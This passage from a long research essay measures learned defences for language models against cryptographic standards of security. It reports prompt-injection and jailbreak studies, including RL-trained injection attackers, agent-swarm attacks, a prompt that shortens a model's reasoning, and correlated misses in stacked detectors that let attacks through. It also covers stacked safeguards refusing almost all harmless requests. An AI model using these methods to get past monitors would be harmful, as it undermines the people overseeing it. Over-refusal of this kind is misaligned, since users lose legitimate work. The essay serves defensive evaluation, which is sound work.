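GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below half, at 42% and 45%. Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme and image associated with the secret. A model told to hide "patience", for instance, wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at ninety miles an hour. Six of the seven models scored well below half under this instruction, and GPT-5.4 was right only 8.8% of the time. Shoup takes the absolute value of the advantage to cover scores below half. An attacker who had learned from its own experiments that GPT-5.4 was usually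 wrong could reverse the model's answers and be right 91% of the time, an advantage of 0.82.

The test found no leak in short jokes, where scores stayed between 46% and 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, which gave the guesser little information. The leak also grew with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leak, but the 70-billion-parameter version reached 84%. The models in the *AgentSecBench* experiment were smaller than any of these, so its confidentiality results may understate how much larger models leak.

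A stronger model also identifies more secrets. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the secrets in its own stories 78% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 identified them in the same stories 87% of the time. A low score may therefore only mean that the guessing model was weak.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines a game in which the challenger picks a context containing private data. The attacker sends a limited number of permitted prompts, reads the replies, and guesses whether the context has a certain property. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random number to keep private and asked them for unrelated things. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly. For the guessing step, the researchers trained a smaller model on examples of each target's replies and used it to try to recover the number.

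For two-digit numbers, the trained guesser recovered the whole number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, it recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini, while a random guess is right once in 10,000 attempts. For eight-digit numbers, it recovered at most 41% of individual digits, against 10% by chance. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing at four digits or more. These figures are the best over many combinations of prompt and guesser, so a typical conversation leaks less.

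Fairoze and colleagues propose that the models leak the protected number because they avoid writing it, which makes it conspicuously rare among the numbers they do write. With Opus, the guesser got 5% of digits right, no better than chance, when the instruction was a terse request for confidentiality, and 64% when it was a long, emphatic policy. A more forceful instruction may therefore make the secret easier to recover.

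They also tested whether a routine text written by an assistant reveals if a given stored memory about its user, such as a health condition, was in the context. Against Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that read the text for explicit mentions had an advantage of 0.058, and a trained guesser had 0.319. The test covered a single user profile.

Both of them detected a memory of four days of leave from work, which the assistant had mentioned outright. If the user had asked for an email to their employer, they may have wanted it to mention the leave. A secrecy game for agents therefore needs a rule about which uses of private data are legitimate, like the leakage function in *AgentSecBench*, and the rule depends on what the user wanted.

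Demanding secrecy for everything can limit a model's accuracy, as Villa and colleagues prove for training data. In their game, the attacker supplies all the training examples except one and offers two candidates for the last. The challenger trains the model with one of the candidates, and the attacker guesses which. Suppose the model tells cats from dogs and no attacker has an advantage above ε. Then swapping the label of one training picture can change the classifier's behaviour only slightly. Once all n labels have been swapped, one at a time, the classifier should give the opposite answers. Adding up the small changes shows that its probability of being right is at most ½ + nε. With a million pictures and ε of one in a billion, the classifier is right at most 50.1% of the time. With ε of one in a million, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Secrecy and accuracy therefore conflict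 only if the designer insists on extremely small advantages, as cryptographers do.

### Deciding who has won

A short program can decide who has won a cipher game, but Villa and colleagues state that no program can implement φ. The probability that φ rejects a result still makes sense mathematically, but nobody can measure it directly, and people who disagree about φ will disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Researchers use exact markers, model judges and policies in place of φ.

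Checking for an exact marker is easy and leaves no room for dispute, but it misses a secret that the model paraphrases or an action that the model describes in other words, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge. All seven models in Holtzman and West's test would have had a perfect score under a rule that searches for the secret word. Such a rule can also produce false positives. If an assistant warns its user that a document's footer asks for a certain string, and quotes the string, the attacker wins the game although the assistant did what the user would want.

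A model judge is a language model that reads the output and decides whether it violates the rules, and it can recognise a paraphrase. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults. Judges are less accurate than people, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. An attacker can fool the judge along with the model. If a defence uses the same judge as a filter, it necessarily scores perfectly, even when the judge misses violations. In the memory experiment, the judge looked only for explicit mentions, so it missed a memory that the text never discussed but that the trained guesser could infer better than chance.

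A policy lists what the agent may do, and the attacker wins if the agent does anything else. Policies suit actions better than markers do, because a program can check a tool call exactly. They miss harm done within the policy, such as when an assistant with permission to pay regular suppliers pays one of them ten times too much. According to Villa and colleagues, *Progent* checks tool calls but not the text an agent writes, and *Conseca* checks each action separately, so an attacker could cause harm through a sequence of permitted steps. A policy that is too strict also produces false wins, for example when the user did want to email a stranger. Some systems have a language model write the policy for each request, which brings back the problem of judging whether the model's output is correct.

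Policies have a more basic problem. If a program can recognise a forbidden action, the developer can run it before every action and block any that are forbidden. The attacker then loses the game against any model, however vulnerable, and all the remaining risk lies in the difference between the policy and what the user wanted. Villa and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper in which Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and others make the same observation about harmful text, that building a filter would be trivial if harm were easy to recognise.

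Markers avoid this problem because the tester knows which string in the input was planted, while a deployed assistant can't identify it unless its filter happens to recognise the format. The forgery game relies on the same kind of asymmetry, since the challenger keeps a list of the messages it has tagged and the receiver doesn't have that list. So a useful test of a learned defence needs a winning rule that the tester can compute and the assistant can't. The secrecy tests meet this requirement, and they also catch paraphrases because the guesser may use anything in the output.

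Rando and colleagues recommend working on narrow, formally defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding, but they accept that demonstrating obvious harm can be valuable without a formal definition. They also warn against expecting quick results. The best-known formal problem in their field, making image classifiers resist tiny changes to the pixels, has had a computable winning condition for a decade and remains largely unsolved.

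### One fixed model and "every polynomial-time attacker"

The AIOracle and noninterference definitions both quantify over every efficient attacker, which in cryptography usually means every attacker that runs in polynomial time. Such an attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a size parameter, such as the key length. A particular language model has no such parameter. If it reads at most 200,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 10 to the power of 1,000,000 possible inputs of full length. Trying them all is infeasible, but their number is fixed, so a program that does so technically runs in constant time.

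Stating a budget in seconds and queries solves that problem but leaves another. One possible attacker is a program that contains the single most effective email for this model and outputs it. The program is short and fast, and it exists even if nobody ever discovers the email. A bound on every attacker within the budget must therefore hold for the best email there is, so limiting the attacker's computing time no longer helps the defender. The same problem arises with a fixed hash function, which has no key. Two inputs with the same output must exist, so a program that prints them exists too. Ciphers avoid this problem because the challenger draws a fresh random key after the attacker's program is fixed, so the program can't have the key built in.

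In the AIOracle game, the challenger trains the model during the game, and the randomness of training serves partly as the key. The attacker must then be a method that works on most models the training process could produce, which makes "every efficient attacker" meaningful again. However, a developer releases one model, and attackers can study it for months. Nobody can train a large model thousands of times to measure an attack method's average success, although this might be possible for small models or for the last stage of fine-tuning.

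The games in *AgentSecBench* have a parameter that can be increased, the length of the random marker. A longer marker makes the model less likely to output it by accident. It does not make the attack harder in the instruction game, because the attacker knows the marker and asks the model to output it.

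## Bounded attackers, the security parameter and negligible advantage

An attacker with unlimited time can break any cipher with a short key by trying every key. In the procedure described in lecture slides from Georgia Tech, the attacker asks the encryption oracle to encrypt a few messages, then encrypts the first message itself under each possible key. When a key gives the right ciphertext, the attacker checks that key against the other pairs. With k-bit keys, this takes at most 2ᵏ encryptions. For DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys that became a US federal standard in 1976, the slides estimate that the search would take about 23 years on average at 25 million encryptions a second. Ten thousand such machines would finish in under a day.

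The one-time pad escapes this attack because its key is as long as the message. Every possible message then fits the ciphertext under some key, and the attacker can't tell which key is right. A cipher with a short key relies on the search taking too long. Even then, a single guess at a k-bit key is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Most security definitions therefore limit the attacker's computation and allow a tiny advantage.

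### Polynomial time and the security parameter

Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit on what a determined and wealthy attacker can do. The formal theory uses a cruder limit, polynomial time. *Mathematical Foundations* (Garg, 2026) defines a program as polynomial-time if, for some constant c, it stops within nᶜ steps on every input of length n. A probabilistic program can also flip coins. The usual security definitions cover every probabilistic polynomial-time attacker.

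Cryptographers find the class of polynomial-time attackers convenient because it doesn't depend on the details of any particular computer. An attacker can also repeat an attack or combine several without leaving the class, because a program that runs a polynomial-time program a polynomial number of times is itself polynomial-time.

The variable in the polynomial is the security parameter, n, which Boneh and Shoup compare to a dial. Whoever deploys the scheme picks a value and makes it public. A higher value makes keys longer, encryption slower and the attacker's problem harder. In many ciphers, n is the length of the key.

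Increasing the security parameter n is useful when the attacker's work grows faster than the user's. Suppose encryption takes n² steps and the best attack takes 2ⁿ. Moving n from 64 to 128 multiplies the user's work by 4 and the attacker's by 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion. Faster computers therefore help the user more than the attacker. If every computer became four times faster, the user could make this change and still encrypt in the same time as before, while the attack would take 2⁶² times longer.

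### Negligible functions

Cryptographers also require the attacker's advantage to shrink as n grows, fast enough to be negligible. A function f is negligible if, for every constant c > 0, there is some n₀ such that |f(n)| < 1/nᶜ for every n ≥ n₀. So f eventually stays below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any fixed power of n. Although 1/n¹⁰⁰ also shrinks quickly, it is not negligible, because it never drops below 1/n¹⁰¹.

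The definition refers to every power of n so that a negligible chance of success stays negligible over polynomially many tries. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability at most f(n) on each try and tries nᵈ times, for some constant d. The chance that at least one try succeeds is at most the sum of the separate chances, nᵈ × f(n). If f is negligible, then for every c it eventually drops below 1/nᶜ⁺ᵈ, so the sum eventually drops below 1/nᶜ. The sum is therefore negligible too. With f(n) = 2⁻ⁿ and n = 128, an attacker who tries n³ times (about two million) succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁷.

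A chance of 1/n² doesn't stay small over many tries. At n = 128 it is one in 16,384, and an attacker who makes 16,384 independent tries will succeed about 63% of the time. Raising n helps very little. The University of Tartu's *The negligible, the noticeable and the overwhelming* calculates that a defender whose scheme fails with probability 1/n² has to set n to 2⁴⁵ to reduce that probability to 2⁻⁹⁰. If the scheme fails with probability 2⁻ⁿ, setting n to 90 is enough.

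### What the definition leaves open at a fixed size

Both definitions describe what happens when n is large enough, without specifying how large that is. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not, yet at n = 128 the second equals 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, which is far smaller than 2⁻¹²⁸. The negligible function doesn't become the smaller one until n reaches about 1,000. It is more dangerous when a negligible function is large at practical values of n. The function 2 to the power −√n is negligible, but at n = 128 it is about one in 2,500. A scheme that gave attackers that advantage would satisfy the definition but be a poor choice for anyone using 128-bit keys.

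Real ciphers also come in fixed sizes. AES, the standard cipher that replaced DES, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, so n can't grow without limit. Course notes from the University of Connecticut (2016) point out that "polynomial" has no meaning in this setting, because a running time can be polynomial only as a function of some variable. The same difficulty arose with language models, since each one has a fixed size.

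Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway developed an alternative, concrete security, which drops the security parameter and states the attacker's budget in numbers. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai et al., 1997) applied it to encryption. A scheme meets a concrete bound (t, q, ε) if no attacker that runs for time at most t and makes at most q queries has an advantage above ε. The scheme's advantage function gives the best possible advantage for each budget. People can then decide whether that advantage is acceptable for the attackers they expect, without having to settle whether the scheme is secure in general.

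In the full version of 2000, Bellare and colleagues compare the older approach to asking only whether a problem has any polynomial-time algorithm, which ignores most of what people want to know about algorithms. They also explain why they limit the attacker's time t and number of queries q separately. An attacker can compute on its own for as long as it likes, but each query needs the victim's cooperation, so q is usually much smaller than t. The time t includes the length of the attacker's program, so an enormous table of precomputed answers counts towards t.

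Concrete bounds are less tidy than asymptotic ones. Slides from Purdue University note that concrete bounds are hard to prove and that hardware keeps improving. Running 2⁶⁰ processor cycles takes nine years on a single 4 GHz processor but less than a minute on the fastest supercomputer. The attacker's budget therefore has to count total work, and an author who wants a bound to stay useful for decades has to leave a wide margin.

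### Guessing a 128-bit key

Suppose an attacker makes 2⁸⁰ different guesses at a 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the chance that one of the guesses is right is 2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, about one in 280 trillion. A million computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 38 years to make that many guesses.

This calculation gives the success rate of one attack, while a concrete bound has to cover every attack. Nobody has proved such a bound for AES. In another chapter of their lecture notes, Bellare and Rogaway instead put forward a conjecture. If t counts the number of AES encryptions the attacker has time for, its advantage in telling AES from a randomly chosen permutation (a scrambling of blocks in which different inputs always give different outputs) is at most about

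t/2¹²⁸ + q/2¹²⁸

up to small constant factors. The first term is exhaustive search. For DES, they suggest t/2⁵⁵ + q/2⁴⁰, where the second term reflects a known attack that uses many encrypted messages, linear cryptanalysis. An attacker with 2⁴⁴ queries can recover a DES key at least half the time, with far less computation than trying all the keys. Someone who looked only at the key length would miss this.

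### Repeated blocks

The second limit comes from the number of queries. In the randomised scheme described earlier, a keyed function turns a fresh random string R into the pad for each message. A variant called counter mode replaces R with a counter. Using a counter made cipher block chaining insecure, but it is safe here because the keyed function receives only the counter, so the attacker's message can't alter its input.

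Bellare and colleagues analysed both versions with an ideal function, which returns an independent random pad for each new input. In the random version, the attacker's advantage grows roughly with the square of the number of messages, because two random strings may coincide, while in counter mode it is exactly zero until the counter runs out. Both versions are asymptotically secure, but the concrete analysis shows that counter mode is better.

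In practice, the keyed function is usually a block cipher. A block cipher must be reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output, whereas the outputs of an ideal function occasionally repeat. An attacker can exploit this difference against counter mode by submitting two long messages, one made entirely of zeros and the other of random blocks. If the challenger encrypts the zeros, the ciphertext consists of the pads themselves, and no block appears twice. If it encrypts the random message, repeats can occur by chance. The attacker therefore looks for a repeat, which shows that the random message was encrypted.

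To find how often this works, suppose the blocks have n bits, where n now stands for the block length. The second block matches the first with probability 1/2ⁿ, the third matches one of the first two with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, and so on. Adding these up for q blocks gives at most

(1 + 2 + … + (q − 1)) / 2ⁿ = q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹

or about q²/2ⁿ⁺¹. Bellare and Rogaway prove that this is the most that any attacker can gain from the difference between an ideal function and a random permutation, however much computing power it has. They also prove that the simple attack of looking for repeats gains at least 0.3 × q(q − 1)/2ⁿ, as long as q isn't too large, so the bound is close to the truth.

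With q = 2³² blocks, q² is 2⁶⁴. If blocks have 64 bits, as in DES, the bound is 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁵ = ½, and the attacker's real advantage is at least 0.3. That many 64-bit blocks is about 34 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection carries in under five minutes. If blocks have 128 bits, as in AES, the bound is 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁶⁵. A longer key would not help with 64-bit blocks, because the bound does not depend on key length. The defender has to change the key before encrypting 34 gigabytes, or use a cipher with larger blocks.

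### Bits of security

People often compress all this into one number. A scheme has b bits of security if an attack with a good chance of success needs about 2ᵇ operations. For an attack with a small chance of success, one common convention divides the number of operations by the probability of success. For the attacker who makes 2⁸⁰ guesses and succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, the result is 2⁸⁰ / 2⁻⁴⁸ = 2¹²⁸, so AES with 128-bit keys has 128 bits of security against that attack.

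A key can be longer than the number of bits of security it provides. RSA, a public-key system, is usually estimated to need a key of about 3,072 bits for 128 bits of security, because its key contains a product of two primes, which can be factored much faster than by trying every possibility.

Two schemes with the same number of bits of security can also differ against a weaker attacker. A 256-bit hash function has about 128 bits of security against an attacker looking for two inputs with the same output, because 2¹²⁸ inputs contain about 2²⁵⁵ pairs. As loup-vaillant.fr's *128 bits of security* explains, halving the effort halves the chance of finding a key but quarters the chance of finding such a pair. An attacker with 2⁹⁶ operations finds a 128-bit key with probability 2⁻³² but a matching pair with probability of only about 2⁻⁶⁴.

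The number of targets matters too. Bernstein (2022) describes an attacker who makes 2⁹⁸ guesses against 2⁴⁰ AES keys at once. If every key was used to encrypt the same known message, the attacker can store the ciphertexts in a table and check each guess against all of them. The attack should then break about 2⁹⁸ × 2⁴⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2¹⁰ keys, or roughly a thousand. Against one key, the same effort would succeed with probability 2⁻³⁰.

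The defender can allow for all of this because each extra key bit doubles the attacker's search and adds almost no work for the defender. AES runs 14 rounds per block with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so encrypting with the longer key takes about 40% more work, while the number of possible keys is multiplied by 2¹²⁸. Encryption is also fast. At the 10 to 100 processor cycles per byte that Boneh and Shoup give as typical, encrypting a one-megabyte photograph takes at most 100 million cycles, a fraction of a second. A defender can also use a longer key to make up for a few bits of security lost in a proof.

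### One per cent in bits

An attack success rate of 1% is about 2⁻⁶·⁶, or 6.6 bits on this scale. At that rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. Even 6.6 bits overstates the defence's security, because the rate is only an average over the attacks tested.

Suppose a company expects an attacker to send 1,000 emails to its assistant and wants at most a one-in-a-million chance that any of them succeeds. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰ and a million is about 2²⁰, each email may succeed with probability at most 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. A defence that starts at 1% would have to halve its success rate more than 23 times. A cipher designer can get an equivalent reduction by adding 24 bits to the key. A learned defence has no key to lengthen, and researchers would have to measure whether something else, such as a larger model or more training against attacks,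 can repeatedly halve the rate with little extra computation.

The company could also reduce q. If the assistant reads only ten emails from any unknown sender, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time instead of almost always. This works as long as the attacker can't easily create new senders.

### The cost of finding an attack

Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, point out that the standard definitions of concrete security count the time needed to run an attack but not the time needed to find it.

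Anyone could carry out the following attack on AES. The attacker asks for the encryptions of 0 and 1, hashes the two results together, and outputs the first bit of the hash. Across the 2¹²⁸ possible keys, this bit behaves like 2¹²⁸ coin flips, which are unlikely to split exactly in half. The typical excess on one side is about 2⁶³ keys, a fraction 2⁻⁶⁵ of the total. A random permutation has far more possible outputs, so its split is much more even. The attacker's advantage is therefore typically around 2⁻⁶⁵, and almost certainly above 2⁻⁸⁰. By comparison, two guesses at the key would give an advantage of only about 2⁻¹²⁷.

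The attacker can improve on this by adding a short string to the input of the hash function. Each string gives a different accidental excess, and some give an unusually large one. The program that contains the best string is fast, but finding that string takes an enormous amount of computation. Bernstein and Lange extend this idea to argue that attacks exist against AES with 128-bit keys and 3,072-bit RSA that would very probably succeed in much less than 2¹²⁸ steps. If so, the usual conjectures about these schemes are false as written. Users are in no danger, because constructing the attacks would take far more computation than a conventional attack. Bernstein and Lange recommend changing the definition so that it admits only attacks that somebody could construct, and measures the resources they use by multiplying the size of the hardware by the time it runs.

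The distinction between running an attack and finding it has no practical effect on AES users. It matters much more for a language model, because sending an injected email takes almost no effort and nearly all the attacker's effort goes into finding wording that works. A useful limit on the attacker's resources would have to cover this search, including queries to the assistant and any computing done on a copy of the model. The attacker may also be able to reuse the wording on every assistant that runs the same model, whereas someone who finds an AES key by exhaustive search can read only one user's messages and has to start again for the next user.

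## Whether any setting of a learned defence acts as a security parameter

Key length works as a security parameter because raising it adds little to the defender's work and multiplies the attacker's by far more, however long the key already is. In the earlier cipher example, going from n = 64 to n = 128 multiplied the user's work by 4 and the attacker's by 2^64, so each doubling of the user's work came with 32 doublings of the attacker's. Going from n = 128 to n = 256 would raise that to 64.

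We can judge a learned defence by the same exchange rate. At a rate of 1, the attacker and the defender have to increase their resources in the same proportion. Below 1, an attacker who matches the defender's increases gains ground. A setting acts as a security parameter only if the rate stays far above 1 however high the defender raises the setting, and the resources needed stay within the defender's means. Developers of learned defences can raise four obvious settings: the size of the model, the amount of training against attacks, the time the model spends reasoning before it answers, and the number of detectors.

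### Model size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) into classifiers for tasks such as telling spam from genuine email. An attack succeeded if it made a classifier change a right answer to a wrong one. Their strongest attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text and repeatedly replaces them, using the model's internals to find promising replacements.

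On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and in a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Attacking a larger model always takes more computation, because the attacker has to run the model. But in Qwen2.5, one of the two families, attacks took similar numbers of steps on large and small models. The attacker's computation therefore rose only about as fast as the computation needed to run the model, an exchange rate of about 1. Someone who attacks an assistant by email doesn't have to supply even that computation, since the assistant's owner runs the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also measures attacks in computation, reports that the benefit of size in Qwen models depends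 on the type of attack.

Progress in models also helps attackers. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a request, such as booking a tutoring session, and planted text is meant to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one that logs vital signs. A group of attacking agents searched for effective wording and shared notes. Every model they tested, including four versions of Gemini, became less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack. Some highly capable open models, such as Kimi K3, resisted poorly anyway. A developer who releases a better model may therefore also be improving the attacks on it, whereas a longer key gives codebreakers no new tools.

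### Amount of adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, train it to respond correctly to those attacks, and repeat. In each round, Howe and colleagues created 200 new attacks against the current version of the classifier and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

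The adversarial training also took little computation. In the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computation spent on pre-training the model had succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pre-training computation, ten times as much as the attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender does this training once and can spread the computation over every user.

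However, the computation an attacker needed grew too slowly. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation GCG needed to reach a 2% success rate as they increased the amount of training. For every model size, this computation grew less than proportionally to the training. If it grew as the square root of the training, for example, the defender would have to quadruple the training to double the attacker's computation.

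Howe and colleagues are more optimistic about raising model size and training together. They found that, for the same amount of training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending. This is possible, but the evidence comes from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the defender would have to run the larger model on every input.

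Training also protects best against attacks like those in the training set. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that added tokens at the end of the text. Large models kept most of their resistance when the tokens came 90% of the way through, but no model resisted reliably when they came at the beginning. More rounds of the same training may therefore reach a limit, whereas a longer key slows a key search whatever order the attacker tries the keys in.

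Developers could train on stronger attacks, such as those that refine their wording by repeatedly querying the target. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that these attacks are useful for testing a finished defence but take too many resources to produce in the thousands that training needs. Developers therefore train on weaker attacks than the ones the defence will face.

### When an attack never succeeds

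A heavily trained model may defeat every attack in a test without enormously increasing the work an attacker must do. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to teach an attacking model to write injections. Two earlier methods of this kind, PISmith and RL-Hammer, scored 0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacking model never succeeded, so it never received a reward to learn from.

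Yin and colleagues trained a small attacking model, with 4 billion parameters, against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. Each target was weak enough for the attacker to succeed occasionally from the start. Given ten tries at each of 560 test cases, the attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. When they skipped Luna in training, it succeeded in only 1.6% of cases against Terra. The finished attacker also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained against.

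The earlier zeros therefore measured the failure of one search method. *RAISED* (2026) describes a training method against injection and reports attempts to attack its models with PISmith. The attack earned no reward in most configurations, but the paper does not present this as robustness, because a failed search is not evidence that no attack exists. The results for Terra suggest that this caution was justified.

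### Reasoning time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more of them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, and separately varied the attacker's resources. They did no adversarial training.

One of their tests was a prompt injection in which the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". The attacker's resource was the number of planted instructions. Adding more made the attack more effective, but its success rate fell to zero in most settings when the model did enough reasoning. In arithmetic tasks, where the attacker filled the prompt with examples of wrong answers, the success rate also tended towards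 zero as reasoning increased, for any fixed number of examples.

The effect was smaller against human attackers. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview produce prohibited content, such as extremist material, without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The average stayed around 16 at the three levels in between, so the number of attempts needed didn't rise steadily with more reasoning.

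In a newer experiment, raising the model's reasoning effort had almost no effect. Yin and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded within ten tries in 48.4% of cases when GPT-5.6-Terra used low effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. Going from low to high removed about a tenth of the successes, which is about 0.15 of one halving. The company that wanted to expose its assistant to 1,000 malicious emails needed to halve the attacker's success rate more than 23 times.

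The two sets of results are compatible if reasoning helps mostly against attacks that the model can recognise once it thinks about them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports this, finding that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust and helps most against attacks that resemble the training data. Reasoning may therefore strengthen the effect of other training but be of little use alone. Zaremba and colleagues also found that extra reasoning made little difference when the rules were ambiguous, because the attacker could look for a phrasing that the rules arguably allowed.

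The attacker can sometimes lower the setting. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, although o1-preview was much more resistant. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning, but encryption doesn't have this problem, because an attacker can't shorten the receiver's key by sending a ciphertext. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resist better with more reasoning, as long as the attacker can't see the intermediate steps. If the attacker can see them, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust.

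Unlike most defences, reasoning usually improves ordinary work as well. But it costs the defender money and adds delay on every input, including harmless ones.

### Stacked detectors

A detector blocks incoming text or an agent's proposed action if it looks malicious. If a developer uses several detectors, an attack succeeds only if all of them miss it. Suppose three detectors each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss an attack with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%. If they all miss the same attacks, the three together still miss 5%, as many as one would alone.

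The number of independent detectors would work well as a security parameter. Each new detector would add a fixed amount of computation and divide the attacker's success rate by 20. Seven would bring the rate below 2⁻³⁰, the level the company with the 1,000 emails needed.

Independence requires the second detector to miss 5% of the attacks that got past the first, the same share as it misses overall. But the attacks that got past the first detector aren't a random sample. They probably include the subtlest ones, which other detectors also find hard. For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both miss as

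p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss 5% and ρ is 0, this gives 0.25%. With ρ as low as 0.2, it gives 1.2%, almost five times as much.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five detectors on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Four were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

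Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. When an action referred to a human counted as a miss, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four to only 1.65. Using judges from different companies helped little. Improving one detector doesn't always improve the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stack of rules and three judges caught nothing new.

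Stacking therefore seems to work when each layer uses a different mechanism, and a developer will probably run out of mechanisms before reaching seven layers. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from areas they weren't written for. Yang's data contained no adaptive attackers, and Yang concedes that someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

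Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers. They put seven safeguards around a small open model, Vicuna-7B, and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests. These attacks were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so the results may not carry over exactly to prompt injection. The attacker knew the defences and searched for combinations of sentences that would get a request through. It succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards. A guard model, which is a separate model trained to recognise harmful text, cut this to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference.

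Without the guard model, the attacker beat the six remaining safeguards together 57.3% of the time, 7.4 percentage points less often than it beat the best of the six alone (64.7%). When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, 47.3% of requests got past all six, so the combination stopped fewer requests than the separate attacks predicted. Two separate runs of the attack against the undefended model also succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap between safeguards may therefore come from some requests being easier to get answered, regardless of what protects the model.

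Even the guard model's 3% attack success rate depended on the attacker. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the first attacker's search budget.

### False alarms

When detectors are combined, their miss rates at best multiply, while their false alarm rates roughly add. If seven detectors each wrongly block 1% of legitimate emails, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%. A company that receives 1,000 legitimate emails a day would lose about 68. The problem is worse for an agent that needs many actions to finish a task, because each action can trigger a false alarm.

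Correlation helps here, because detectors that block the same legitimate emails block fewer in total. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack did worse than this calculation suggests, although they had tuned its filters to block only 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. Vicuna refused 8% of harmless requests without any safeguards, and the full stack refused 83%. The stack refused 23 requests that no single safeguard refused, because some safeguards change the text or instructions that later ones see. One safeguard, a standing instruction that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests, raised refusals of harmless ones from 8% to 39% and did nothing against the attacker. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

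Raising a learned defence's setting can make the system less useful, so the developer has to report usefulness at each level. A longer key does not have this problem, since the receiver still decrypts every genuine message correctly.

### What would show a full pass

None of the four settings meets every requirement for a security parameter. Adversarial training comes closest to meeting the requirement on effort, but the attacker's effort rose more slowly than the defender's. Stacking detectors would meet the growth requirement if developers could keep adding independent ones. More reasoning time cut the success rate of some simple attacks to zero but hardly affected a trained attacker, and model size had no consistent effect without further training.

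To show a full pass, researchers would have to raise one setting through several doublings and measure the resources an attacker needs at each level to reach a fixed success rate, such as 1%, including those spent searching for effective wording. The attacker's resource use would need to rise by a large factor, say 30, each time the defender's doubled, without the factor shrinking or the assistant completing fewer legitimate tasks.

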